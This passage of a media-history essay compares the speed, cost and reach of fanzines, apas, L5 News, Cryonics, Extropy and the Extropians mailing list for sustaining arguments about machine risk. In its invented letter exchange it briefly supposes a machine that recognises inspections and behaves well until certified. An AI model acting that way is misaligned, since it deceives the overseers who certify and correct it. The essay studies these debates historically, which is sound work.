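The participants also disagreed about how much safety is enough. Yudkowsky's opponents wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards and a "technological immune system" against new dangers, much as Donaldson had suggested in 1989 against hostile nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He said he would consider humanity's survival a success, even if it meant a conventional war.

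Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the "paperclip maximizer", a well-known example of an AI that destroys humanity to make as many paperclips as possible. Vita-More said they had all known one another for decades and were good people, but were "not aligned".

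## Time, cost and reach compared

The six cases come from different decades and are unevenly documented, so the table uses one well-documented example of each medium where possible. *Spaceways* represents the fanzines. FAPA in late 1975 represents the apas, because the November issue of its official magazine, *The Fantasy Amateur* (1975), contains nearly all the figures. FAPA then had 65 members, who paid $2 a year ($1 overseas) and had to contribute at least eight pages of writing a year, in 68 copies. Another 21 names were on the waiting list. Prices are those of the year shown, and "est." marks an estimate.

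| | Fanzines | Apas | *L5 News* | *Cryonics* | *Extropy* | Extropians list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | From 1930 | From 1937 | 1975–1987 | From about 1980 (est. from volume number) | 1988–1996 | From 1991 |
| Interval between issues | 7 weeks (average) | 3 months | 1 month, later sometimes 2 | 1 month | 6 months (average) | None |
| Shortest reply found | 4 months (*Astounding* letters, 1947) | 3 months | 2 months, to an article elsewhere (1980) | Same issue; otherwise 2 months (1989) | Same issue; otherwise the next | 54 minutes (1999) |
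| Cost to read | 10 cents an issue (1938) | $2 a year, members only (1975) | $20 a year (1977) | $20 a year (1989) | $13 for three issues (1996) | A fee (amount unknown) until about 1995, then free with internet access |
| Cost to reply | Postage | Eight pages a year in 68 copies | Postage | Postage | Postage | Nothing extra |
| Readers | Over 100 buyers | 65 members | 1,589 subscribers (1977); about 9,500 members (1984) | 389 Alcor members (August 1989); other subscribers unknown | Several hundred to several thousand (est.) | Unknown; about 2,000 people wrote, 1996–2003 |
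| Who decides what appears | Editor | Each member | Editor | Editors | Editors | Each subscriber |
| How newcomers find old material | Other fans' copies (est.) | Members' copies and two indexes | Unknown for the time; now partly online | Back issues at $2 | Back issues at $7 (1997) | Public archive from 1996; earlier messages private |

A letter to a magazine cost its writer a stamp, but the editor had to pay to print it and had good reason to be choosy. In FAPA the writer paid for the printing. The minimum of eight pages a year, in 68 copies, came to 544 printed pages. FAPA itself spent very little. Its August 1975 mailing cost $58.12, or about 90 cents a member, and a third of that went on padded envelopes. People waiting to join had to write to the secretary about every issue of the official magazine, and lost their place if they missed two.

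Computer networks were not cheap at first either. In *A Network and its Ephemera before the Internet*, Prickman describes science-fiction fans of the 1980s using General Electric's network after eleven at night, when the hourly charge was lowest. The Extropians list also charged its subscribers, but it had stopped a little over three years before Burch (1998) set out new rules for it in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*.

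### Five replies in each medium

Ruth, Paul and Mei, the letter writers invented at the start, can show how long an argument takes. Ruth claimed that machines would escape their owners' control. Paul replied about refusing unchecked designs, Ruth about rival firms, and Mei about certifying machines as governments certify aircraft. Suppose Ruth now objects that a clever machine, unlike an aircraft, might recognise an inspection and behave well until it was certified. Mei then proposes certifying only machines too weak to fool the inspectors, and raising the limit as the tests improve. That makes five replies, each answering the last.

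The problem with certification doesn't appear until the fourth reply. A reader who saw only the first three might think certification had settled the matter, so it matters how long a discussion in each medium takes to reach a fourth reply.

The next table assumes that everyone answers at the first opportunity and that every issue comes out on time. It uses the two-month delay seen in practice for *L5 News* and *Cryonics*, and the three hours Hanson took to answer Finney in 1998 for the list. The last column gives the time if four people instead answer Ruth at once and she then answers them all together.

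| | Time per reply | Five replies in a row | Four at once, then an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanzine (*Spaceways*) | 7 weeks | 8 months | 3 months |
| Apa (FAPA) | 3 months | 15 months | 6 months |
| *L5 News* | 2 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| *Cryonics* | 2 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| *Extropy* | 6 months | 2½ years | 1 year |
| Extropians list | 3 hours | 15 hours, or a day or two with sleep | 6 hours |

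The pace assumed for FAPA is realistic. The three replies in the 1943 argument about war probably took nine months, or one per mailing. Larry Shaw replied just as promptly in 1944. According to Prickman, Walter Daugherty attacked him in the January mailing in an article called "To Hell with You, Larry T. Shaw", and Shaw answered in the next mailing with "Rats Will Eat You, Walter J. Daugherty", a six-page, point-by-point rebuttal.

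Delays were common. Redd Boggs, who edited the November 1975 mailing, warned members that it would be late because his wife had fallen seriously ill. Terry Jeeves, a member in England, posted his poll ballot the day his bundle arrived, but it still missed the count. Missing one deadline prolonged an argument by three months in FAPA and by about six in *Extropy*.

Some delays were also avoidable. An apa can publish more often. A directory kept by Vancouver CommunityNet lists ANZAPA, an Australian and New Zealand apa with 22 members that mails about 240 pages every two months. Five replies there would take ten months instead of fifteen. A magazine editor can show an objection to the author before printing it, and print the reply with it. If replies were printed in pairs, the five would take six months in *Cryonics* and eighteen in *Extropy*. In January 1990, Alcor printed a letter by Harris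 and an article by Donaldson in the same issue as Ralph Merkle's replies to both.

Parallel replies save even more time, because the delay in print depends on how many times people answer one another and hardly at all on how many people write. FAPA could carry Ruth's four critics and her answer in six months. Readers would then have four objections, each with only one answer, which nobody would have challenged. Mei could not build on Ruth's point about rival firms, because she, Paul and the two others would all have written before Ruth made it.

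*Extropy* came out so infrequently that it limited how far any argument could go. If each issue after the first had carried one reply to a claim made in the first, the argument would have reached its sixteenth reply when the magazine left print in 1996. On the mailing list, at three hours per reply, sixteen replies would take two days.

### How much the list carried

The list's public archive has about 130,000 messages, or about 45 a day over the eight calendar years from 1996 to 2003. The real rate was probably a little higher, because the archive starts in the summer of 1996. The *Extropians* index for August 2000 shows 53 a day.

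Converting messages into pages allows a comparison with an apa. In the quiet week of 1994 for which Wilson forwarded the statistics, the average message was 2,548 bytes long, or about as many characters. If a typed fanzine page holds 3,500 characters, 45 such messages a day would fill about 33 pages. At that rate, the list would have matched FAPA's 197-page mailing of November 1975 in six days, the 351-page mailing of summer 1953 in 11 days, and the 1,219-page 100th mailing in 37 days. In three months it would have produced about 3,000 pages.

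These figures are rough because they are based on 24 messages from one week and a guess about typing. They also include headers and quotations from earlier messages. If those made up a third of the text, the list produced 22 pages of new writing a day and needed eight weeks to match the 100th mailing. Even so, it produced far more than any of the print media. The first three issues of *L5 News* had 14 pages in total, according to the National Space Society's *L5 News 1975 Issues*, and its *L5 News 1977 Issues* lists 48 pages for January to March 1977. The list could fill 48 typed pages in about two days.

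At two minutes a page, a subscriber would have needed more than an hour to read each day's 33 pages, and most of them would have been unrelated to any one argument. Subjects in August 2000 included soy safety, gun laws, intellectual property and extreme hiking. Harry Warner could put a FAPA mailing aside after two weeks and think about his answer until the next deadline. A list subscriber who thought for two weeks would have had about 600 more messages to read before replying.

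### The five tests

The next table shows whether each medium ever met each requirement of a sustained argument, on any subject. Some of the exchanges spanned more than one publication.

| | Precise claim | Published reply | Author's answer | Third person joins | Record for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanzines and letter columns | Yes: the 1947 checkerboard puzzle | Yes: Miller's solution | Not found: Miller's critic had the last known word | Yes: that critic | No: few later fans saw old issues |
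| Apas | Yes: Stanley on war, 1943 | Yes: Davis's article | Yes: Stanley narrowed his claim | Yes: a *YHOS* writer had begun the dispute | Weak: new members got no earlier mailings |
| *L5 News* | Yes: seabed rules would apply to the Moon | Yes: Smith, in another magazine | Partly: from Carolyn Henson, not Ratiner | Yes: Henson | Weak: no full index found |
| *Cryonics* | Yes: Harris's odds, 1989 | Yes: Perry, same issue | Yes, but on profits: Donaldson to Krueger | Yes: Donaldson and Smyth, on the odds | Partly: cheap back issues |
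| *Extropy* | Yes: Hanson on uploads, 1994 | Yes, but on anarchy: the forum in no. 6 | Yes: "A" took part in that forum | Yes: Bell, in the same forum | Partly: back issues on sale |
| Extropians list | Yes: Yudkowsky's doubling times, 1998 | Yes: Hanson | Yes: Yudkowsky, within three hours | Yes: Sullivan | Yes from 1996; no before |

The first four columns show that people could argue properly in print. The puzzle is the weakest example because it appeared in a professional magazine and had a provable answer. The argument about war in FAPA is a stronger example because its subject was as open-ended as the future of machines, and Stanley still conceded points when criticized.

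The results are much worse for machine risk alone. In the fanzines and letter columns, no known letter or article makes a precise claim about it. FAPA had Warner's remark about the laws of robotics and Speer's questions in reply. Drexler's 1984 article in *L5 News* and Hanson's in *Extropy* made precise claims about advanced machines, but neither has a known reply in the same publication. Bellmore answered Donaldson's argument about robots in *Cryonics* with a single sentence. On this evidence, no exchange about machine risk in these print media got beyond its first reply, although a fuller search of old fanzines and apa mailings could still turn up a longer one. The 1999 thread on the Extropians list met all five requirements.

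Old articles were hard to find in all of the print media. Keith Lofstrom wrote an article for *L5 News* in about 1982 on the launch loop, his proposed way of getting into space. In *Off topic, 1980-1985 L5 News*, Lofstrom (2023) reports that he had lost his copy and asks whether anyone has an index to the issues from 1980 to 1985. He had just spent three hours putting his other copies in order. A newcomer who does not know that the article exists would have little chance of finding it.

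Apas are even harder to search. Prickman, who wrote about a large collection at the University of Iowa, points out that a library could scan the contents pages to find every mailing a member contributed to. But these pages do not show whom each member was answering, so a researcher would have to read the comments to follow an argument. Libraries also have reasons not to put whole mailings online. The writers still own the copyright, and many described their private lives on the understanding that only other members would read about them.

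The list's archive is far easier to search, but some of its dates are wrong. The August 2000 folder is labelled as running from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some subscribers' computers were set to the wrong date.

### Speed, open entry and a shared record

Speed, price and volume differed only in degree, since an editor with more money or helpers could have published more often, and some apas did. The public Extropians list differed in kind because anybody could join and write to everyone without asking an editor or waiting for a place, and anybody could look up what subscribers had already written. Magazine editors chose which letters to print, and FAPA was open only to its 65 members. FAPA's previous editor had let members send in a few items by other people, but Boggs announced in 1975 that he would no longer circulate them.

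Email did not bring these advantages automatically. In its first years the list was as fast as it ever became, but it was private and in other ways closer to an apa. Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, recalled that most of the early subscribers already knew one another. Even after the list opened, the institute controlled who could stay. The 1998 rules banned personal insults and let the institute remove anyone without notice, although it promised to try to settle complaints privately first and to look for a panel of ordinary members to hear appeals. Unlike a magazine editor, the institute normally acted only after a message had reached everyone.

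The private years also left newcomers without a record of earlier discussions. In August 1996 Finney reread some messages he had saved since joining five years earlier. His first had been about the book *The Big Bang Never Happened*, which the list was discussing again. He could compare the two discussions because he had kept copies, which someone who joined that summer would not have had.

The next day Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, suggested that one volunteer collect everybody's saved messages and their permission to publish them. A program would then delete everything by people who had not agreed, including passages that others had quoted. This would have saved part of the record, but arguments would have been missing the replies of anyone who refused permission or could no longer be found.

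## Could print have sustained an argument about machine risk?

Some people in this circle blamed paper while still publishing on it. Eric Drexler did so in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and at greater length in a 1987 essay, "Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge". Hypertext is computer text with links from one document to another. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) reissued the book with a letter about how his hopes had turned out.

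Drexler thought print handled complicated arguments better than television did, but he complained that the weeks or years between an article and its answer "slow debate to a crawl". He also objected that a printed article cannot direct readers to later replies. If a magazine prints a mistaken claim in March and a devastating reply in September, somebody who finds the March issue in a library five years later will probably never see the reply, so people go on believing the mistake.

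He also pointed out that short criticisms were hard to publish and hard to find, so a reader could infer very little about an idea from knowing of no objection to it. We can infer just as little from the lack of any known reply to his 1984 article on AI in *L5 News*.

In the 1987 essay he complained of paper's "sluggish distribution and awkward access", and estimated that criticism of a bad idea could take up to a year, according to a review by Tom Breeden. The journal *Social Intelligence* did not print the essay until 1991.

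### Links that run both ways

Mark Miller, a programmer on the hypertext system Xanadu, made a similar complaint in *The Open Society and Its Media* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 1994), published in no. 12 of *Extropy*. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", had been planning Xanadu since the 1960s. Miller explained that he had rejoined the project in 1988 "largely because of fear about the dangers of nanotechnology". He thought nobody was clever enough to solve those dangers alone. At the time he saw better media for public argument as the only hope, though he no longer believed that when the article appeared.

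Ruth's invented letter about machines escaping their owners shows how Xanadu's links would work. Paul could attach his objection to the exact sentence he disputed, without asking Ruth or an editor to change her text. Anyone who opened her letter, even years later, could follow the link from that sentence to his objection. Ruth could put a "detector" on her letter to notify her whenever somebody linked to it. If Mei quoted the sentence through the system, Paul's objection would be visible in her article too, because both documents would draw on the same stored copy of it.

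Readers could then look for the best argument against whatever they were reading, and for the best reply to that argument. They could also notice when nobody had a good answer, as people do in conversation. The lack of a good answer would mean more than it does in conversation, because many more people would have had the chance to give one.

Miller and colleagues thought one-way references could even make people more narrow-minded. They described an honest student who wants to understand a rival school of thought. She follows her own teachers' references and reads the passages they have criticized most successfully, which leaves her more convinced that her teachers are right. She rarely finds the rivals' best attacks on her teachers, because her teachers' books don't refer to them.

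They also expected important documents to attract many worthless comments, so they let readers choose to see only links endorsed by people they trusted.

These links would have helped in at least one case. James Hughes's criticism of Robin Hanson's article on uploads took about two years to reach Hanson, and a detector could have alerted him to it at once. But the links would have done little for Thomas Donaldson's dilemma about robots in *Cryonics*, because they only help people find criticism that somebody has already written. Donaldson wrote for the magazine that printed Brett Bellmore's one-sentence objection, so he could hardly have had trouble finding it.

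### What happened to the idea

Xanadu never properly tested the idea. In 1995 the magazine article *The Curse of Xanadu* described it as the computer industry's longest-running story of a product that never arrived, after more than 30 years of development. *Project Xanadu*, a retrospective on Gwern.net, reports that one of Xanadu's programmers recalled that it took about a week to turn the source code into a program he could run.

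Others tried to add such links to the World Wide Web. According to a talk on the Bootstrap Institute's website, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, ran a project to let people comment on web documents and link other people's pages together. A program called CritLink provided two-way links to exact passages. *Are We Smarter Yet?* (2006), a blog by a former member of the Xanadu team, reproduces an unnamed contributor's view that CritLink worked and attracted a lot of interest, but too few people kept using it for it to be worth maintaining. The contributor thought this was because it was awkward to use, and that newer software could do better.

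*Project Xanadu* expresses doubt that better software would be enough. It describes seeing the system's standard demonstration at a party in December 2024, in which lines ran from the Book of Genesis to commentaries on particular passages. It concludes that few texts need such treatment and calls the design "a solution in search of a problem". It also warns that spammers abuse two-way links on the open web. It compares Xanadu with Arbital, a later website that Eliezer Yudkowsky envisioned, and says that Yudkowsky was Arbital's only real user. But it praises the backlinks on the author's own site, which show readers where other pages mention the one they are reading. This experience is therefore stronger evidence against linking every sentence than against helping readers find replies.

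Search engines solved part of that problem in another way. In *Are We Smarter Yet?*, a blogger admits that around 1990 he persuaded many of his colleagues that search engines were impossible, because each would need disk space proportional to everyone else's combined.

In 2006 Drexler was still disappointed. He wrote that the web presented knowledge and nonsense "almost as equals" because readers of a controversial page could not easily see the best criticisms of it. Yet amateurs had already been arguing about machine risk online for years. The 1999 thread on the Extropians list relied on email and on subscribers quoting one another, without Xanadu's links. Such an argument could therefore take place without the remedy Drexler and Miller proposed, although the remedy might have improved it.

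### The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*

Print had already carried a long argument about a danger to humanity. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began in Chicago in December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its founders, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith, had both worked on the atomic bomb project. Many of its contributors had too, including Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller.

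The *Bulletin* was not rich and relied on subscriptions and donations, some from a fundraising committee that Albert Einstein chaired. But most of its writers already had salaries from universities or laboratories, and editors and politicians knew they had helped build the bombs they warned about. Max More had no such advantage when he collected money from *Extropy*'s distributors.

It appeared every two weeks at first and later monthly, so readers waited about as long for replies as they did in *L5 News* or *Cryonics*. They waited because they had seen what one bomb could do and because governments were about to make decisions. In the autumn of 1945 Congress was considering a bill that many of the scientists thought would give the army too much power over atomic energy. They lobbied against it, and in August 1946 President Truman signed a law that put a civilian commission in charge. As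 in the Moon Treaty campaign, worried readers had an official to persuade and a limited time to do it.

Hiroshima also ended the secrecy. In June 1945 Rabinowitch had helped write a report that warned the government of a nuclear arms race and opposed using the bomb on Japan without warning. He and his colleagues had worked out much of their case before the *Bulletin* existed but could not print it.

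The *Bulletin* also carried arguments about weapons that nobody had built. In a radio discussion in February 1950, more than two years before the first test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb, Szilard said that such bombs could be designed to spread enough radioactive dust to kill everyone on Earth. The *Bulletin* printed the discussion, and that October it published calculations by the chemist James Arnold, who had checked the claim and could not rule it out. His answer took eight months, longer than the average gap between issues of *Extropy*, but it was still useful because Szilard's claim was precise enough to check by calculation.

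The *Bulletin* is strong evidence that a slow magazine could carry an argument about human extinction. But it had a recent catastrophe, expert writers and some money all at once, so it is much weaker evidence about what the amateur magazines lacked.

### Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel

An exchange in the weekly journal *Science* helps to separate these advantages, because it had expert writers but no catastrophe. On May 6, 1960, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned there about machines that learn, such as a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener feared that such machines might act too quickly for people to understand a mistake in time to correct it. He therefore wanted people to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was "the purpose which we really desire".

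He illustrated the problem with a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish on a magic monkey's paw for £200. They get the money as compensation for their son's death in an accident at work. The paw grants exactly what they asked for, and they had not thought to add that their son should live.

Samuel published a reply on September 16, nineteen weeks later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote. He argued that it had no will of its own and, apart from rare malfunctions, produced nothing that people had not put in. The intentions were still the programmer's, even if he failed to foresee all the consequences of his instructions.

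Samuel had a good answer to the fear that a computer might one day turn malicious, but Wiener's warning did not depend on malice. In the story of the monkey's paw, the couple's disaster comes from their own wish. Wiener could have explained this in a paragraph, and Samuel could then have argued that programmers can test a machine before they rely on it. Wiener's natural reply would have been his point about speed.

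*Science* printed no known answer from Wiener. He returned to the subject in a short book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, in 1964, the year he died. Both men had standing and a place to publish, and *Science*, a weekly, could have carried several more replies by the end of 1961. Wiener also knew how scientists sustained a public argument, since he had written for the *Bulletin* in the 1940s. But the best example of a learning machine in 1960 played checkers, and no reader of *Science* had to make a decision that depended on who was right.

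The exchange was also easy to lose track of. Donaldson raised a closely related problem in *Cryonics* 29 years later, and there is no sign that anyone pointed him to the earlier exchange. Drexler had described this weakness of print well.

### A debate in one issue of *Whole Earth Review*

The print debate about nanotechnology was longer than the one about AI because an editor arranged it. In the summer of 1990 the quarterly *Whole Earth Review*, which had already covered nanotechnology, published four pieces in a row by Drexler and Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist who had studied chemistry. In his introduction to *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), Kevin Kelly wrote that people had argued about nanotechnology's consequences while assuming it was inevitable, and that critiques of whether the technology could work had been "nonexistent in the public discourse".

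The debate had begun that January, when Garfinkel told Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, that he did not believe in nanotechnology. Brand invited him to write down his objections. The four pieces in the debate appeared together about half a year after that conversation. At one piece per issue, they would have taken nine months to appear.

Drexler numbered his answers to Garfinkel's points from 1 to 17 and said he was imitating hypertext. Garfinkel cited those numbers in his response, so a reader could trace each objection through the pages without a computer.

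Some of the answers improved the argument. Drexler conceded that he had sometimes written as if assemblers would add single atoms, when in general they would probably move small reactive groups of atoms. He also agreed that assemblers could not use X-rays to find molecules. Garfinkel had quoted Rick Danheiser, an MIT chemist, as saying that one of Drexler's designs contained a ring of atoms that could not exist. Drexler telephoned Danheiser and reported that they agreed on the principle. Such rings react with one another even at 25 degrees above absolute zero, but a machine could hold them apart.

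Other answers missed the point. Garfinkel asked how the rings could last in a computer if they began "to disintegrate" at that temperature, although Drexler had been describing a reaction between rings that meet. He also asked how parts would get onto the conveyor belts that fed an assembler. Drexler had already said that simpler machines, working somewhat like enzymes, would collect molecules from the surrounding liquid and load them. A harder question would have been whether such loaders would work. The two men partly misunderstood each other even though each had the other's text, with numbers, in front of him.

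They also disagreed about whether slow publishing was to blame for chemists' doubts. Drexler said there was "a lag in publication" in new fields that cross disciplines, so MIT's chemists might well not know about his calculations of how much the parts would vibrate. Garfinkel replied that "an astounding number of people are familiar with his work". He thought scientists resisted because Drexler wrote about what nanotechnology "will do" when nobody had built any. Both could have been right, since Drexler meant particular calculations and Garfinkel meant Drexler's general reputation.

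Some scientists dismissed or avoided Drexler's ideas for reasons unrelated to the speed of publishing. When Garfinkel showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists, many laughed. Others would not comment, to stay away from "science fiction masquerading as scientific controversy". Danheiser's reason was kinder. He thought Drexler was making chemistry glamorous to high-school students, and he hesitated to "puncture their balloon".

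Arthur Kantrowitz, who championed the science court, had also shown how much an organizer could do. In an experiment at Berkeley that Drexler describes, a geneticist and a biochemist argued about the health risks of the Love Canal chemical dump before a panel of graduate students. After several weeks of meetings and some public cross-examination, both sides and the panel agreed on eleven statements of fact and set out what they still disputed. Nobody is known to have arranged anything similar on machine risk in the 1980s, though the method did not require a computer network.

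### Four explanations

Slow publication does not seem to have been the main obstacle to arguments about machine risk. They got no further in the quicker magazines, and they did not stop because people ran out of time. *Cryonics* was monthly and sometimes printed replies in the same issue, but Donaldson's robots got one sentence. FAPA was quarterly and carried three replies about war. *L5 News* continued for 29 months after Drexler's article on AI, long enough for fourteen replies at one every two months.

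The slowness of print does explain some smaller failures, such as the guesswork in FAPA's argument about war, and it limited any argument in *Extropy*. Drexler also complained that old articles were hard to find. This probably did more harm, because each writer on machine risk started over with little help from earlier writers.

Lack of pay and professional standing might seem a better explanation. The *Bulletin*'s writers had both, and the chemists who refused to speak to Garfinkel were protecting theirs. Standing also affected who would answer Drexler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, debated assemblers with him in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, seventeen years after *Engines of Creation*. Drexler believed the exchange made it easier for young researchers to discuss ambitious goals, though he is not a neutral judge.

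The argument between den Otter and Yudkowsky lasted much longer than the one between Wiener and Samuel, even though none of the main writers in the 1999 thread was an established AI researcher and the list paid nobody. Money and standing help a magazine to survive and can bring an argument to the attention of governments, but a few determined amateurs can argue without them.

A third possibility is that these publications attracted optimists, who saw no reason to discuss dangers. This would explain why Hans Moravec's forecast that robots would replace people drew no known protest when *Extropy* printed it. It does not explain the fanzines, whose readers enjoyed stories about disastrous robots and included pessimists about technology, or *Cryonics*, where Steven Harris gave humanity and the frozen at best an even chance of surviving nanotechnology. *Extropy* also published Miller's fear of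 nanotechnology.

Optimism can even help sustain an argument, because an argument needs two sides. In 1999 den Otter was outnumbered on the list, and Yudkowsky's enthusiasm gave him something to attack. A magazine whose contributors already feared intelligent machines might have printed more warnings and just as few replies. Debate suffered from a particular kind of optimism, the belief that the outcome would be good or acceptable whatever people did, because that belief left nothing to argue about.

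The remaining explanation is that AI was too weak to seem urgent. If so, experts would have lost interest as quickly as amateurs, which fits the exchange in *Science*. People would also have argued more readily about dangers that were closer or affected them personally. Consistent with this, cryonicists spent their energy on coroners and legal bills, and the L5 Society on a treaty. Readers of *Cryonics* did argue about nanotechnology, which nobody had built either, but they were relying on it to revive them.

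On this evidence, the weakness of AI at the time explains more than any of the other explanations, but it cannot explain everything. AI could not do a researcher's job in 1999 any more than it could in 1989, yet subscribers argued for ten days about whether to build a superhuman one. Yudkowsky made the question urgent because he intended to help build it, and den Otter was trying to stop him. People can feel that such an argument matters before a working machine exists, but they are more likely to when they can talk to someone who plans to build one.

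Moravec wanted machines to succeed humanity and wrote for *Extropy*, so any reader could have tried to dissuade him in the next issue. Somebody did argue with him on the mailing list that year.

### The journal and the list, 1991 to 1996

For about five years the same circle had both a journal and a mailing list, so its behavior in the two can be compared. If the medium mattered most, machine risk should have drawn many replies on the list and few in the journal. If the cause was weak AI, optimism or lack of standing, which were the same in both places, there should have been almost no discussion of machine risk in either.

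Extropy printed almost no debate about machine risk. It ran Moravec's article in no. 10 and Hanson's on uploads in no. 13, and there is no known reply to either. But in July 1993, between those two issues, Moravec and Hanson were arguing on the list about whether people could live on their investments once machines had taken their work. They were writing about the same subject in the same year, and they answered each other only on the list, where replying was easy.

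This supports the explanation based on the medium, but it is a single exchange, and it survives only because somebody kept a copy of that month's digest. It was also mainly about how people would make a living, and it does not show that anyone on the private list argued at length about whether people could keep control of the machines. Quick replies did not guarantee an argument either, since the list had dwindled to 24 messages a week by the spring of 1994.

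The list may also have taken replies away from the journal. A subscriber who had already emailed Hanson about what was wrong with his draft had little reason to write to the editor six months later. Nos. 2 to 6, published before the list opened, provide a partial check on this. They included a forum on anarchy but no known argument about machine risk, so the journal could host a debate but was leaving this subject out even before email competed with it.

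The list differed from the journal in more than speed. The journal had editors but anyone could buy it, while the list was private and its members published whatever they liked. A subscriber could send the list a two-line objection that would have looked odd in a journal of essays.

A better test may still be possible, because More told Yudkowsky in 1999 that he had kept nearly all of the early messages. If the messages from 1991 to 1993 contain long disputes about controlling intelligent machines, the journal's contributors wanted to have that argument and its format was holding them back. If the messages are mostly about cryptography, taxes and life extension, faster mail made little difference until somebody joined who planned to build an intelligent machine.
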